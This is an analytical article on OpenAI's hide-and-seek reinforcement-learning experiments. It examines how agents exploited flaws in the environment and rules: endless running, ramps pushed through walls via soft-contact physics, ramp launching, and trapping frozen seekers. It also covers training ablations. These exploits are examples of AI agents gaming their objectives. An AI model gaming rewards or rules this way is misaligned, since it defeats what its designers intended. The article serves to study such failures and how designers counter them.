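| Endless running | Hiders | An arena without a boundary | The designers added walls and a penalty |
| Ramp removal | Hiders | The way MuJoCo computes contact | None |
| Ramp launching | Seekers | The agent's own force, a ramp and a wall; exact cause unknown | None |

### Running away behind a box

The first versions of the arena had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward from the seekers forever, holding it up to block the seekers' view. OpenAI's caption and *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* both describe a box instead of a wall. Dharna and colleagues may have meant an elongated box, which looks much like a piece of wall.

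Because a grab holds the box at a fixed distance and angle, a hider can back away from the seekers while keeping the box between itself and them. In a closed arena, the hider soon runs into a wall, and the seekers can come around the box from both sides. On an endless plane, the seekers all follow from roughly the same direction, so one box can hide the hider from all of them.

A hider dragging a box moves more slowly, but it has a head start. If the early versions had the same timings as the final game, and the hider starts running at the first timestep from about where the seekers stand, it runs for 240 timesteps while they run for 144. The seekers then can't catch it before the episode ends if it moves at more than 60% of their speed ($144/240 = 0.6$).

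It isn't clear how often this happened. OpenAI wrote in a caption that hiders learned to run away "in rare cases", while Dharna and colleagues wrote that the hiders "would always win". Both can be true if few training runs produced the strategy but it nearly always worked once hiders had learned it. The strategy may have been rare because a sealed fort already earns the maximum of +144, so hiders that had learned to build one reliably had nothing to gain by running.

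### Walls and a penalty

The designers added walls around the arena and the penalty of −10 for leaving it. Baker and colleagues did not specify whether the penalty applies once or at every timestep an agent spends outside. A one-time penalty would be a weak deterrent, because a hider that ran away and stayed hidden would still finish on +134. The penalty therefore probably applies at every timestep, where it would far outweigh the +1 reward for hiding.

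Dharna and colleagues presumed that the penalty was a backup in case agents escaped the walls. But Baker and colleagues listed the presence of exterior walls among the features they varied between games, so some games apparently had no outer walls. The penalty may have been meant for those games, where nothing else kept the agents in.

A wall changes the environment so that hiders can't run away, while a penalty changes the reward so that running away, though still possible, no longer benefits them. Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes into flawed rewards and flawed environments. They wrote that this one could easily have gone under rewards, but they put it under environments because the designers had changed both.

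Dharna and colleagues applied the same test to StarCraft II agents that learned to leave the field. The agents ran out of the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well for them. Dharna and colleagues counted the problem as a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed the boundary rules. If the researchers had added a penalty instead, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

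Classifying the behavior by how the researchers later fixed it is slightly odd, since the agents did the same thing whichever fix they chose. In hide-and-seek, the environment seems more to blame than the reward. The reward for staying out of sight described what the designers wanted, but they had not put a boundary around the arena.

### Pushing ramps out of the arena

In its caption for the second exploit, OpenAI wrote that hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area." Dharna and colleagues inserted their own details into that text, writing that a hider pushed the ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. One of them, Jeff Clune, had commented on OpenAI's manuscript in 2019, so he may have known about the exploit first-hand.

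Removing a ramp is better for hiders than locking it, because seekers can still use a locked ramp to start surfing. If both ramps are outside the arena, seekers have nothing to climb, and hiders don't need to lock spare boxes.

This suggests that the hiders did not reliably remove ramps in the runs that produced the six stages. If they had regularly removed both ramps, box surfing and the defense against it would have been of little use. Either ramp removal came from a different version of the game, or it remained uncommon in these runs.

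In the main game, the boundary penalty applies only to agents that leave the play area, so a hider can stay inside and push a ramp out without losing reward. In their simpler arena, which has a single room in one corner, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for taking an object outside. They did not explain why they added this rule, so it may or may not have been a response to ramp removal.

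### How solid objects can overlap

To see how a ramp could pass through a wall, it helps to know how MuJoCo stops objects from passing through each other in the first place. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the basic equation of motion as

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T}f.$$

Here $M$ describes the masses of the bodies, $\dot{v}$ is their acceleration, and $c$ includes effects such as gravity. The forces that agents apply to themselves are part of $\tau$. In the last term, $J^{T}$ converts $f$, the forces from contacts and other constraints, into the coordinates of the moving bodies. A wall therefore resists a ramp only through the force $f$ that the engine computes.

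Many simulators compute contact forces under a strict rule that two touching bodies can push on each other or move apart, but not both at once. This treats the bodies as perfectly hard. With friction included, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and many engines take shortcuts. MuJoCo drops the strict rule and finds the forces by minimizing a convex function, which is much easier because there are no false low points to get stuck in.

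The resulting contacts are soft. Two bodies can overlap a little, and the contact force then pushes them apart. MuJoCo's developers defend this as realistic, because all physical materials give way slightly under pressure. Soft contacts also let the engine calculate force from motion. If a robot pushes on a perfectly hard wall and nothing moves, the engine can't tell from the robot's motion how hard it is pushing. If the wall is soft, the engine can calculate the force from the small dent.

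A slight overlap between two bodies is harmless if the engine pushes them back the way they came. When a ramp is pressed into a thin wall, the shortest way out is back into the arena until the ramp is more than halfway through. After that, the shortest way out may be on the far side, and the force meant to separate the two can push the ramp the rest of the way through.

The engine also advances time in small steps, so a fast object can get deep into a wall between calculations, but speed alone is probably not enough here. If the wall were 20 centimeters thick and the engine took 100 steps per second (both numbers are invented), a ramp would have to travel at 10 meters per second to get from the surface to the middle in one step. A hider that keeps pushing a ramp into a corner seems a more likely cause. The two walls push back in different directions, and the ramp's thin edge could work its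 way into the joint between them. That would fit the need for just the right angle. OpenAI published no analysis of the contact forces, so this explanation is likely but not established.

Objects can pass through each other in other simulators too. *Contact and Collision*, a chapter of the manual for the ArtiSynth physics simulator, recommends smaller time steps or thicker objects when this happens. The person building the simulation chooses both. MuJoCo's developers describe the time step as perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust, since too large a step makes the simulation unstable and too small a step wastes computing time. Ramp removal is therefore more plausibly a fault of the physics engine than box surfing is, but OpenAI's choice of walls and time step may have contributed.

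### Launching from a ramp

The third exploit helped the seekers. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI posted on Twitter that seekers "can launch themselves upward" if they run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Tech Monitor (2019) embedded the post and said the seekers got a bird's-eye view of their opponents.

A short flight can help the seekers even if the flying seeker lands outside the fort, because they score for every timestep in which it sees a hider from the air. Landing inside would usually raise their score more.

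OpenAI did not explain what throws the seeker upward. Its wording could mean that the seeker pushes a ramp into the wall or that it runs up a ramp already leaning against the wall.

Ordinary momentum could account for at least some of the height. A seeker pushes itself with a horizontal force $F$, and on a slope part of that force acts uphill. Ignoring friction and rolling, a seeker of mass $m$ on a ramp with angle $\theta$ accelerates up the slope at

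$$a = \frac{F}{m}\cos\theta - g\sin\theta.$$

If the force is large enough, the seeker keeps speeding up as it climbs. If it leaves the top at speed $v$, still moving along the slope, it rises a further $v^2\sin^2\theta/(2g)$. At 6 meters per second and 45 degrees (also invented values), that is about 0.9 meters. The wall may just keep the ramp from sliding away when the seeker runs into it.

The contact solver could add to this. If a fast seeker sinks into the sloping face of the ramp, the engine pushes it out, and part of that push points upward. MuJoCo's documentation describes a mild version of this effect, in which an object resting on a soft surface with some overlap should rise a little when something pushes it sideways. A rise that small wouldn't launch anything, so the overlap would have to be unusually deep for this explanation to work.

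Repeating the launch with a smaller time step would help separate these explanations. The seeker should still reach about the same height if momentum carries it, but a push caused by a deep overlap should shrink or disappear. OpenAI did not report such a test. In its captions, it attributes ramp removal, but not launching, to contact physics, which weakly suggests that the causes differ. However, in another post from the same day, quoted by The Sociable, OpenAI said the agents used tools "to break our simulated physics", but did not specify which behaviors it meant.

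Launching is also hard to distinguish from the ordinary ramp use of the third stage, because a seeker that gets over a wall from a ramp already depends on its speed. Launching may be a more extreme version of the same skill, in which case the existing ramp defense would work against it too.

### When the exploits appeared

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post gives an episode count for any of these three exploits, or the share of games in which agents used them. The closest either comes is the phrase "in rare cases" in the caption about endless running.

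The long plateau before box surfing is therefore not evidence that a similar one preceded the other exploits. Hiders might have discovered ramp removal after 20 million episodes or 400 million. According to Dharna and colleagues, endless running appeared in early versions of the game, so it doesn't belong on the same timeline as the six stages. They describe running away first, then box surfing, then ramp removal, but OpenAI published no dates that would confirm the agents discovered them in that order.

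### Building environments without exploits

Baker and colleagues described box surfing and the other exploits they listed as "unwanted behaviors" and called for research into ways to generate environments without them. This is a little inconsistent with the rest of the paper, which presents box surfing as the fifth of six steps in the agents' progress.

The known fixes deal with one problem at a time. The boundary penalty discourages agents from leaving, but a hider can still push a ramp out. Thicker walls might keep the ramps in, but they wouldn't affect surfing. A smaller time step should make every contact more accurate, but halving it doubles the physics steps needed for the same amount of play, and the experiment already took days to run.

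Designers also have to know about an exploit before they can write a rule against it. Dharna and colleagues concluded from the hide-and-seek experiments that designing an environment is often an iterative process of training agents and fixing the flaws they exploit. The agents therefore do much of the testing, and any flaw they haven't yet found stays in the game.

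## Trapping the frozen seekers in the food protection game

OpenAI also trained agents on variants of hide-and-seek. An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes one of them, the food protection game, in which the hiders have to keep the seekers away from food. Before the seekers could move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and shut them in with boxes, an exploit that required no unusual physics.

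### The rules

Three hiders play against two seekers, with seven elongated boxes and 50 pellets of food. Each pellet the seekers eat gives them +3 points and the hiders −3, so eating all the food would give the seekers +150 and the hiders −150.

An episode lasts 200 timesteps. The seekers are frozen for the first 100, called the preparation phase, and the hiders are frozen for the last 60, so both teams can move only during the 40 timesteps in between.

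The freeze at the end makes it hard for the hiders to guard the food themselves. A hider standing in a gap between two boxes can defend the gap for 40 timesteps, but then it can't react to the seekers, so the hiders need a defense that still works after they freeze. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, and seven long boxes are well suited to that.

### How the trap works

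After about 70 billion samples (units of recorded play) of training, the hiders trapped both seekers by pushing them into the corner and boxing them in while they were still immobile.

The numbers of agents suit this plan well. One hider can push each seeker, which leaves the third hider free to fetch boxes. With that division of labor and some invented timings, a game could go like this:

1. By timestep 20, two hiders have reached the seekers and started pushing them toward the same corner. The third hider grabs a long box.
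2. By timestep 60, both seekers are in the corner. The third hider has placed its box along one side of them.
3. The hiders close the other side with a second box and lock both boxes in place, so that the seekers can't move them.
4. At timestep 100 the seekers wake up in a small cell. The hiders have 40 timesteps left to fix any gaps.
5. At timestep 140 the hiders freeze. The boxes stay where they are, and the seekers eat nothing.

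The agents are spheres, so a seeker pushed slightly off center rolls away to one side, and the hider has to keep correcting its direction. The corner makes the end of the push easier because its two walls stop the seeker from slipping sideways.

The corner also saves boxes, since it already provides two sides of the cell. If two boxes close the other sides, the hiders have to seal three joints, one where the boxes meet and one at each wall. A ring of seven boxes around the food has seven joints, and a seeker can get in through a gap at any of them. The trap is also the same size however widely the food is spread, because it encloses two agents instead of 50 pellets.

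Hiders can probably benefit from a crude version of the trap too. Suppose each seeker normally eats a pellet every five timesteps, so the pair eats 40 in the 100 timesteps when they can move. If the hiders only push them far enough away that each seeker spends 20 timesteps travelling back, the pair eats 32, and each hider loses 24 fewer points. Adding one box might delay the seekers further. Hiders can earn more reward from each of these improvements before any of them has completed a trap, much as they could from a half-finished fort in the main game.

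### A gap in the freezing rule

A frozen seeker only loses the ability to move itself. It still has a body that other agents can push around.

The seekers behave as if freezing them removed their own contribution to $\tau$ in the engine's equation of motion but left the contact forces $f$ unchanged. The simulator prevents two agents from occupying the same space, as Quanta Magazine noted. A hider that keeps moving into a frozen seeker therefore pushes it out of the way.

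The physics works as intended here, and the trap exploits a gap in the game's rules. In playground hide-and-seek, the equivalent would be carrying the seeker into a shed while they are still counting. People would say the rules should have forbidden that.

OpenAI wrote that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in ways its builders did not intend. The trap clearly exploits the environment. Box surfing does too, but it depends on a force that no real body could apply to itself, whereas the trap would work the same way with real balls and boxes.

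Making the seekers immovable during preparation would stop the hiders from pushing them, but the hiders could still build a cell around each seeker where it stood. Without the corner, they would need more boxes, and if the seekers were far apart, they would need two cells, so building a fort around the food might become easier. Keeping the seekers out of the arena until preparation ends would be more reliable, because the hiders would have nobody to trap.

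The seekers are also frozen at the start of the main game, and hiders could presumably push them there too, but trapping seekers is not one of the six stages. A likely reason is that hiders in the main game only have to protect themselves, and once they can seal a room, a trap would gain them nothing. In the food protection game, the safe area has to be large enough for the food, so a fort takes more work to build and a trap is more attractive by comparison.

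### The penalty for standing near walls

The food protection game had a penalty of −1 for being near a wall. By default it applied only after the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a version without the penalty and in one where it applied for the whole episode. The hiders learned to trap the seekers in all three versions, but at very different speeds.

| When the wall penalty applied | Samples before the trap appeared | Equivalent in games |
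|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | 175 million |
| After preparation (the default) | 70 billion | 350 million |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | 700 million |

The last column assumes that one sample is one timestep of a whole game. If each of the five agents contributes its own sample at every timestep, the numbers of games are five times smaller. Either way, the default penalty doubled the training needed, and the penalty for the whole episode doubled it again. These ratios are approximate because the counts are rounded.

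The size of the rewards helps explain why the penalty didn't prevent the trap. Suppose the penalty applies at every timestep. A hider that spends 30 timesteps near the walls to push a seeker into the corner and close the cell loses 30 points. If the seekers would otherwise have eaten 40 pellets, a complete trap saves the hider 120 points, so the trap is still worth building.

But a hider that is only starting to learn can lose points by trying this. In the earlier example, pushing the seekers away without shutting them in saved each hider 24 points. A hider that spends 30 timesteps near the walls to do this now ends up 6 points worse off than if it had left the seekers alone. Training would then discourage pushing the seekers away, even though trapping them fully would increase the hider's reward. Some hiders have to come closer to completing the trap by chance before the reward begins to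 favor it, and that probably takes longer.

The timing of the penalty also affects how the hiders have to carry out the trap. Under the default rule, they can work beside the walls without penalty until timestep 100. After that, a hider that stays to fix a gap is penalized at each timestep, and if it is still there when the hiders freeze at timestep 140, it may be penalized for the remaining 60 as well. The hiders therefore do best to finish the trap early and then walk away. When the penalty applies from the start, they have to do the pushing quickly or do as much of the work as they can away from the walls.

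The wall penalty delayed the trap and changed its form, but the hiders still learned it. The main hide-and-seek run lasted about 120 billion timesteps. If samples are timesteps, a run of that length with the penalty always on would have ended about 20 billion samples before the trap appeared, and the researchers might reasonably have concluded that the penalty had prevented it.

The main game's −10 penalty for leaving the play area directly punishes the unwanted behavior, whereas the penalty for being near a wall punishes something that usually accompanies trapping seekers in a corner. Seekers can still be pushed while they are frozen, which is the actual problem.

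### Food as a second reward

Baker and colleagues also tried two variants that rewarded the hiders for eating food as well as for staying out of sight, so the hiders had an incentive to leave a safe hiding place. OpenAI's released code includes food versions of hide-and-seek, which a user can select by changing the program's settings.

With food in a fixed place, the agents went through four stages of strategy, compared with six in the main game. The two teams therefore still drove each other to new strategies, even with the added reward for food.

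When the food moved, the results depended on the size of the region that contained it. To eat safely, hiders presumably have to enclose the whole region, because a small fort around the food's current position is no use once the food is somewhere else. The table gives the results for three region sizes. The last two columns are calculated assuming the region is square.

| Side of the food region, as a share of the arena's side | Result | Share of the arena's area | Length of wall needed, relative to the smallest region |
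|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | Large forts after 15 billion samples | 2.8% | 1 |
| One fifth | Large forts after 45 billion samples | 4% | 1.2 |
| One quarter | Hiders ignored the food | 6.3% | 1.5 |

Going from one sixth to one fifth makes the fort's walls only 20% longer, yet the hiders needed three times as much training to learn to build it. At one quarter, they did not learn to build it and went without the food, even though it was still worth points.

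The number of boxes may explain part of this. If four long boxes can surround the smallest region without gaps, the largest needs six, and the hiders have to find, drag and lock all of them in the same preparation time. An unfinished large fort also leaves the hiders in the open with the food, and a single gap lets the seekers see them. A small fort without food is much easier to finish and still earns the full reward for hiding, so hiders that have already learned to build one have a good alternative.

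A larger reward for food might not have solved the problem. It would have made hiders more willing to run out for a pellet, but no better at moving six boxes into a ring.

These results help explain why the agents did not build a fort in the food protection game. Agents trained in the same way could learn to build large forts around food, and at the smallest size this took less than half as many samples as the fastest version of the trap. The two games differ too much for a close comparison, but it seems more likely that the trap was the easier of two good defenses than that the agents were unable to learn to build a large fort.

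The hiders learned to trap seekers even when a penalty made trapping less rewarding, but they failed to build a fort around the largest food region, although they would have been rewarded for it. For reward designers, the size of a reward matters less if agents rarely get far enough to collect it.

The failure at one quarter might have been a very long delay. If the training needed keeps growing with the region's side at the rate seen between one sixth and one fifth, a region of one quarter would take, very roughly, 170 billion samples ($45 \times 1.25^{6} \approx 172$). Two measurements are far too few to trust this extrapolation. But if samples are timesteps, the estimate is well above the 120 billion of the whole main run, so hiders that ignored the food throughout a run of that length could still have learned to use it with more training.

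## Training runs in which the later stages did not appear

Some training runs in the main hide-and-seek game also failed to reach the later strategies. Baker and colleagues included several of them in the conference version of their paper, *Emergent tool use from multiagent autocurricula* (2020), as ablations, which are experiments that repeat the training with one part of the system changed. They changed the amount of play per training step, the networks, or how much the arenas varied.

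### Less play per training step

Each training step used a batch of recorded play. The default batch was 64,000 chunks of 10 timesteps, or about 2,700 episodes of one agent's experience. With this batch size, the agents took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defense.

Halving or doubling the batch size made little difference to the number of episodes needed for training. Larger batches mainly reduced training time, because they required fewer training steps for the same number of episodes.

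With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached ramp defense. According to the paper, these runs "never converged", which suggests that training broke down. According to OpenAI's post, the agents did not reach it "in the allotted number of episodes", so they may have run out of time. Neither account gives the number of episodes allowed or the stage the agents had reached by the end.

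One possible reason is that a smaller batch is less likely to contain a rare success, such as a seeker getting over a wall with a ramp. Another is that PPO works badly when the batch shrinks and the other settings stay the same. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) traces part of this problem to how PPO limits its updates. PPO measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the latest batch, so smaller batches reset the starting point more often.

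In the simplest form of PPO, the policy can change much faster on the same amount of gameplay data if that data is split into smaller batches. With clipping at 0.2, the objective for one large batch rewards raising an action's probability from 10% to 12%, but no further. If the same data is split into eight batches, each can raise the probability by another fifth, and it can reach 43% ($10\% \times 1.2^8$).

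A small batch also gives a noisier estimate of how to adjust the network, so each adjustment should be smaller. For Adam, a common method of making these adjustments, Hilton and colleagues divided the step size by the square root of the reduction in batch size, or about 2.8 for an eightfold cut. Without this correction, training on their 16 test games became highly unstable at the smallest batch sizes, which were 256 times smaller than their default. OpenAI made a far smaller cut in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues mentioned no step-size correction in their account of the batch-size runs.

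OpenAI's Dota 2 agents did learn from small batches. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the team of agents that beat the world champions. Its tests of early training used batches as small as about 123,000 timesteps, which is between the two sizes that failed in hide-and-seek (80,000 and 160,000). The agents needed about 2.5 times as many updates as with a batch eight times larger, but only about a third as much play.

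So a batch of that size doesn't by itself make training fail. But each Dota timestep covered five heroes, and agents were often rewarded for things like collecting resources, so useful examples were less rare than in hide-and-seek. Repeating OpenAI's 8,000-chunk run with smaller adjustments would help show whether the problem was missing examples or unstable training.

### Changes to the networks

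The default value network received the full state of the game. Baker and colleagues also trained agents whose value network received only what the agent itself could see. In a separate test, they replaced the attention mechanism, which compares objects to one another, with a simpler design that processes each object alone and then pools the results.

| Networks | Stage | Million episodes | Hours |
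|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ramp use | 76.6 | 19.7 |
| Value network limited to the agent's view | Ramp use | 89.2 | 22.1 |
| Default | Ramp defense | 132.3 | 34.0 |
| Pooling instead of attention | Ramp defense | 145.4 | 30.8 |

When the value network did not receive the full state, the seekers needed 16% more episodes to learn to use ramps, and the hiders never learned to defend against ramp use within the same compute budget. Baker and colleagues concluded that giving the value network the full state was "critical" at this scale.

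The difference between the default and limited networks may be smaller than it sounds. If the limited network had also needed 16% more episodes for ramp defense, it would have learned it after about 154 million episodes, or 38 hours. With a time limit of 35 hours, only the default network would have reached that stage. Baker and colleagues did not publish the time limit.

Ramp defense might also suffer more than ramp use, because a hider that locks a ramp at the edge of the arena spends the rest of the game in a fort, where it can't see the ramp. A value network limited to the hider's view gets no direct information about whether the seekers are stuck outside or about to get in, which makes it harder to credit the lock. However, OpenAI Five reached champion level without a value network that had access to the full game state. DeepMind's StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, did use one, and Berner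 and colleagues left the idea for future work on Dota.

The hiders in the table also responded to ramps much more slowly than in Baker and colleagues' main account of the stages, which puts ramp defense only 10 million episodes after ramp use. In these tests the default agents took about 56 million. Both default rows work out to 3.9 million episodes an hour, so they probably describe the same setup. If forts appeared at 25 million episodes here too, the seekers took about another 52 million to learn to use ramps, and the two teams were about equally slow. Hiders may therefore not adapt faster than seekers, at least in the early stages, and the explanations for that difference may be unnecessary there.

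The other design choices mattered less. Pooling took 10% more episodes than attention but 9% fewer hours, because it needs less computation. Giving each agent its own policy also slowed learning, but all the stages still appeared.

### Fewer kinds of arena

Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of hide-and-seek, keeping the batch size constant, and counted the stages that appeared. Variety helped, although it usually makes a task harder because agents have to cope with more situations. In Dota 2, for instance, increasing the number of heroes from 17 to 80 made early training about 20% slower.

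| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

The top row is the standard game. Every stage still appeared when the teams were fixed at one hider against one seeker, and when the number and shapes of the boxes were also fixed. Box surfing therefore doesn't depend on teamwork or on practicing with different sets of boxes.

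Removing the walls had the biggest effect on which stages appeared. When Baker and colleagues did this in the standard game, four stages remained. The seekers still learned to use ramps and the hiders still learned to stop them, but box surfing did not appear. In one-against-one games without walls, only two stages appeared. Fixing the boxes and then the starting positions made no further difference.

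A single failure may explain all four missing stages, since each later strategy is a response to the one before it. If hiders can't reliably build forts, none of the later strategies has a purpose.

In some of the less varied versions, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, much like the endless running in early versions of the arena. A hider that can escape this way has less reason to build a fort, and fewer forts would also hold back the later stages. These runs give some idea of the conditions that favor the exploit.

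The four-stage version needs a different explanation, because its hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. Perhaps the hiders left too few boxes for the seekers to surf on. Without walls, hiders have to build the whole fort out of boxes. If a fort takes four boxes, a game with six leaves two for the seekers, and a game with three or four leaves none. The run may also have been too short. Even in the standard game, surfing took 380 million episodes to appear, and Baker and colleagues did not report how long they trained each version.

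### Easy layouts or cheap forts

Baker and colleagues described tool use as a hard exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. Random walls could make this exploration easier.

Varied layouts may help because they could occasionally include one in which a hard strategy is easy to discover by chance. For example, in one game in a hundred, a hider might start in a room with a single doorway and a long box right beside it, where one accidental push seals the room. Training reinforces that push, and the hiders can then learn to seal rooms where the box is farther away or there are two doorways.

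Or walls could help simply because they make forts easier to build. A hider in a room has to close one or two gaps, while a hider in the open has to build a barrier all the way around itself. This would be just as true if the walls were in the same place in every game.

These are hard to tell apart. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a hider has a 1 in 100 chance of closing any given gap by accident.

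| Arena | Gaps to close | Chance of an accidental fort |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| The same two-door room in every game | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A one-door room in 1% of games, no useful walls in the rest | 1 in those games | About 1 in 10,000 |

The two arenas with walls produce accidental forts at the same rate, one because every game is fairly easy and the other because a few games are very easy. (The real chances should be less extreme, since hiders also earn reward for half-finished forts.)

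Baker and colleagues compared random walls with no walls, so they changed both the variety of the layouts and the effort needed to build a fort. They did not test a version with the same walls in every game. That version would have shown whether easily built forts were enough for the agents to go through all six stages, or whether they would stop after two without varied walls.

The comparison of team sizes also changed two things at once. Without walls, agents in teams of one to three reached four stages and lone agents reached two, but the teams were larger on average as well as more varied. Three hiders can build a ring of boxes much faster than one. A version with three hiders in every game would have helped to show whether team size or variety mattered.

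Baker and colleagues found that the minimum number of elongated boxes could "drastically" affect how much data the agents needed. The agents presumably needed more when fewer long boxes were available, because a short box leaves more of a gap open. Forts were then harder to build, although the layouts were no less varied. This offers some support for the idea that it matters how easily agents can build forts, but it isn't decisive, because a shortage of long boxes would also make very easy layouts rarer.

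Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, also drastically increased the data needed. If only the hider that locked a box can unlock it, a teammate can't move a box that was locked in the wrong place. Early in training, when hiders lock things more or less at random, this could spoil many forts. Baker and colleagues gave no figures for either change, so their effects can't be compared with those of removing the walls.

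### A single room in the corner

OpenAI also built a simpler game, the quadrant environment, which has one room in the lower right corner. The room has one or two doorways, and only their positions change in the layout of the walls. Hiders can start anywhere, but seekers always start outside the room. There are two square boxes inside the room and one ramp either inside or outside it.

The agents went through four stages, the same as the first four in the main game. The hiders pushed the boxes into the doorways and locked them, and then the seekers dragged the ramp to the outside of the room and jumped in. In this version, agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders could not leave a ramp locked at the edge of the arena. They learned to pull it into the room before closing the doorways. In one game, a hider brought in the ramp while its teammate dragged a box out of a corner and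 passed it over.

The agents got as far as ramp defense in a game whose walls varied far less than in the main game. This makes it less likely that they need constantly changing rooms to learn the first four strategies. But this game also has a ready-made room with two boxes in it, so hiders have little to build. Learning to build a fort is much easier there than it would be in the main arena with fixed walls.

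Baker and colleagues did not explain why box surfing never appeared here, but the rules make it nearly useless. A seeker needs a ramp to climb onto a box, and the hiders have taken the only ramp indoors. Nobody can lock the ramp, so if the hiders forget it, the seeker can drag it straight to the room and has no reason to ride a box. The boxes are also usually out of reach, either locked in the doorways or shut inside.

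The later stages were therefore missing from the quadrant environment for a different reason than in the small-batch runs. Agents trained with a batch of 8,000 chunks failed to learn ramp defense, which other agents had learned in the same game. The quadrant environment probably had no fifth strategy of this kind, so more training would not have helped.

The released code, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, includes a trained policy for the quadrant environment, so anyone who can get it running could count how often the hiders bring the ramp inside.

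### Weakening a monster in Dota 2

While training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, OpenAI had already deliberately made a hard task easy some of the time. The task was to beat Roshan, a powerful monster that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early in training, the agents were too weak to beat it. By the time they were strong enough, according to Berner and colleagues, they had learned never to go near it.

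The team therefore randomized Roshan's health between zero and its full value. If every value is equally likely, the monster has less than a tenth of its full health in one game in ten, and even weak agents may be able to kill it. They can then learn that attacking Roshan is sometimes worthwhile, and apply this to games where it is stronger. A hider that first seals an easy room and later a hard one would be learning in much the same way.

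Training also discouraged the Dota agents from attacking Roshan, because a hero that attacks too early is likely to die. Agents in hide-and-seek may be slow to discover a strategy, but they have less reason to learn to avoid it, because a seeker that drags a ramp to the wrong place mostly wastes time.

The agents did learn to play with Roshan. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) still listed the monster among the parts of Dota 2 that its agents could not handle. A month later, it announced that it had added Roshan and other features "simply by integrating new features and randomizations", which many people had expected to take another year. Berner and colleagues randomized Roshan's health to make the task easier to learn. This probably helped, but they reported no comparison with agents that always faced Roshan at full health, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it helped.

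An earlier OpenAI success, in Dota, has the same weakness. In March 2017, the company's first Dota agent, which played one against one, could beat scripted bots but became confused against humans. The team then randomized properties such as health and speed during training, and the agent began to beat humans. But it had also trained for longer by then, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that randomization caused the improvement.

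OpenAI ran a proper comparison for another randomization. Its agents tended to move around as a group of five, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. To discourage this, the team randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes, the main paths between the two bases, and penalized it for leaving them. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments and found that the assignments had provided little benefit.

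## Hide-and-seek rebuilt by other groups

Other researchers have rebuilt hide-and-seek several times since 2019, usually to test a faster simulator or a new training method. Where they reported what the agents learned, the agents had again built forts and used ramps. None described box surfing or the other exploits, but most of these experiments gave the agents little time or reason to discover one.

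### The full game again

The closest repeat of the main experiment is in an appendix to *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for spreading reinforcement learning over more than ten thousand processor cores. The researchers used the same mix of agents, boxes, ramps and random walls as OpenAI. The four stages they listed match OpenAI's first four, ending with hiders locking all the ramps before building a shelter.

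The first four strategies were therefore not a fluke of OpenAI's own training runs. The absence of the fifth, surfing, is harder to interpret. Seekers could have surfed if the movement and grabbing rules were the same as OpenAI's, but OpenAI's agents needed another 270 million games after ramp defense to learn to surf, so a much shorter run would probably have missed it.

### Thousands of games a second

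Few groups have the computing resources for a run that long. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the resources needed with Madrona, a framework for building simulators that run on a graphics processor (GPU), which they described in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*.

Each copy of OpenAI's released program simulates one game on one processor thread. Shacklett and colleagues attribute its slowness to the Python code around MuJoCo, which applies the rules and works out what each agent can observe. Madrona instead runs thousands of games together. It keeps the agents from all the games in one table and the objects in another, and it performs each operation, such as checking which objects touch, for every game before starting the next operation. This suits a GPU, which is fast at doing the same thing to a lot of data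 at once.

One consumer GPU running 32,000 games in parallel simulated 1.9 million timesteps a second, or about 7,900 whole games. OpenAI's program simulated 6,900 timesteps a second, or about 29 games, on the same computer's 32-thread CPU. The GPU alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers gave each GPU thread a separate game to run, without the shared tables, the speed fell to 45,000 timesteps a second, slower than their own CPU version.

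Shacklett and colleagues estimated that one GPU could get through the 115 billion timesteps needed for all of OpenAI's stages in about a day and a half. (They count seven stages, while Baker and colleagues count six.) They also estimated that forts and ramp use would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days for OpenAI's program on the same computer. The four-hour and 40-day figures match the time needed just to simulate 100 million games, without running or updating the networks. In preliminary training tests, simulation took only 54% of the time, so the four-hour estimate is probably too low.

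The table applies the published speeds to OpenAI's episode counts.

| Strategy | Million games | OpenAI's training speed | Madrona, simulation only | Madrona, with training | OpenAI's program on the same computer, simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp use | 100 | 26 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 40 days |
| Box surfing | 380 | 97 hours | 13 hours | 25 hours | 153 days |
| Surf defense | 458 | 117 hours | 16 hours | 30 hours | 184 days |

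Shacklett and colleagues measured the Madrona simulator's speed over eight games in each parallel world and did not report any strategies, so the Madrona columns are not training results. Their estimate assumes that agents would need as many games in Madrona as they did at OpenAI, but seemingly small changes to OpenAI's setup, such as giving each agent its own lock, drastically increased the amount of play needed.

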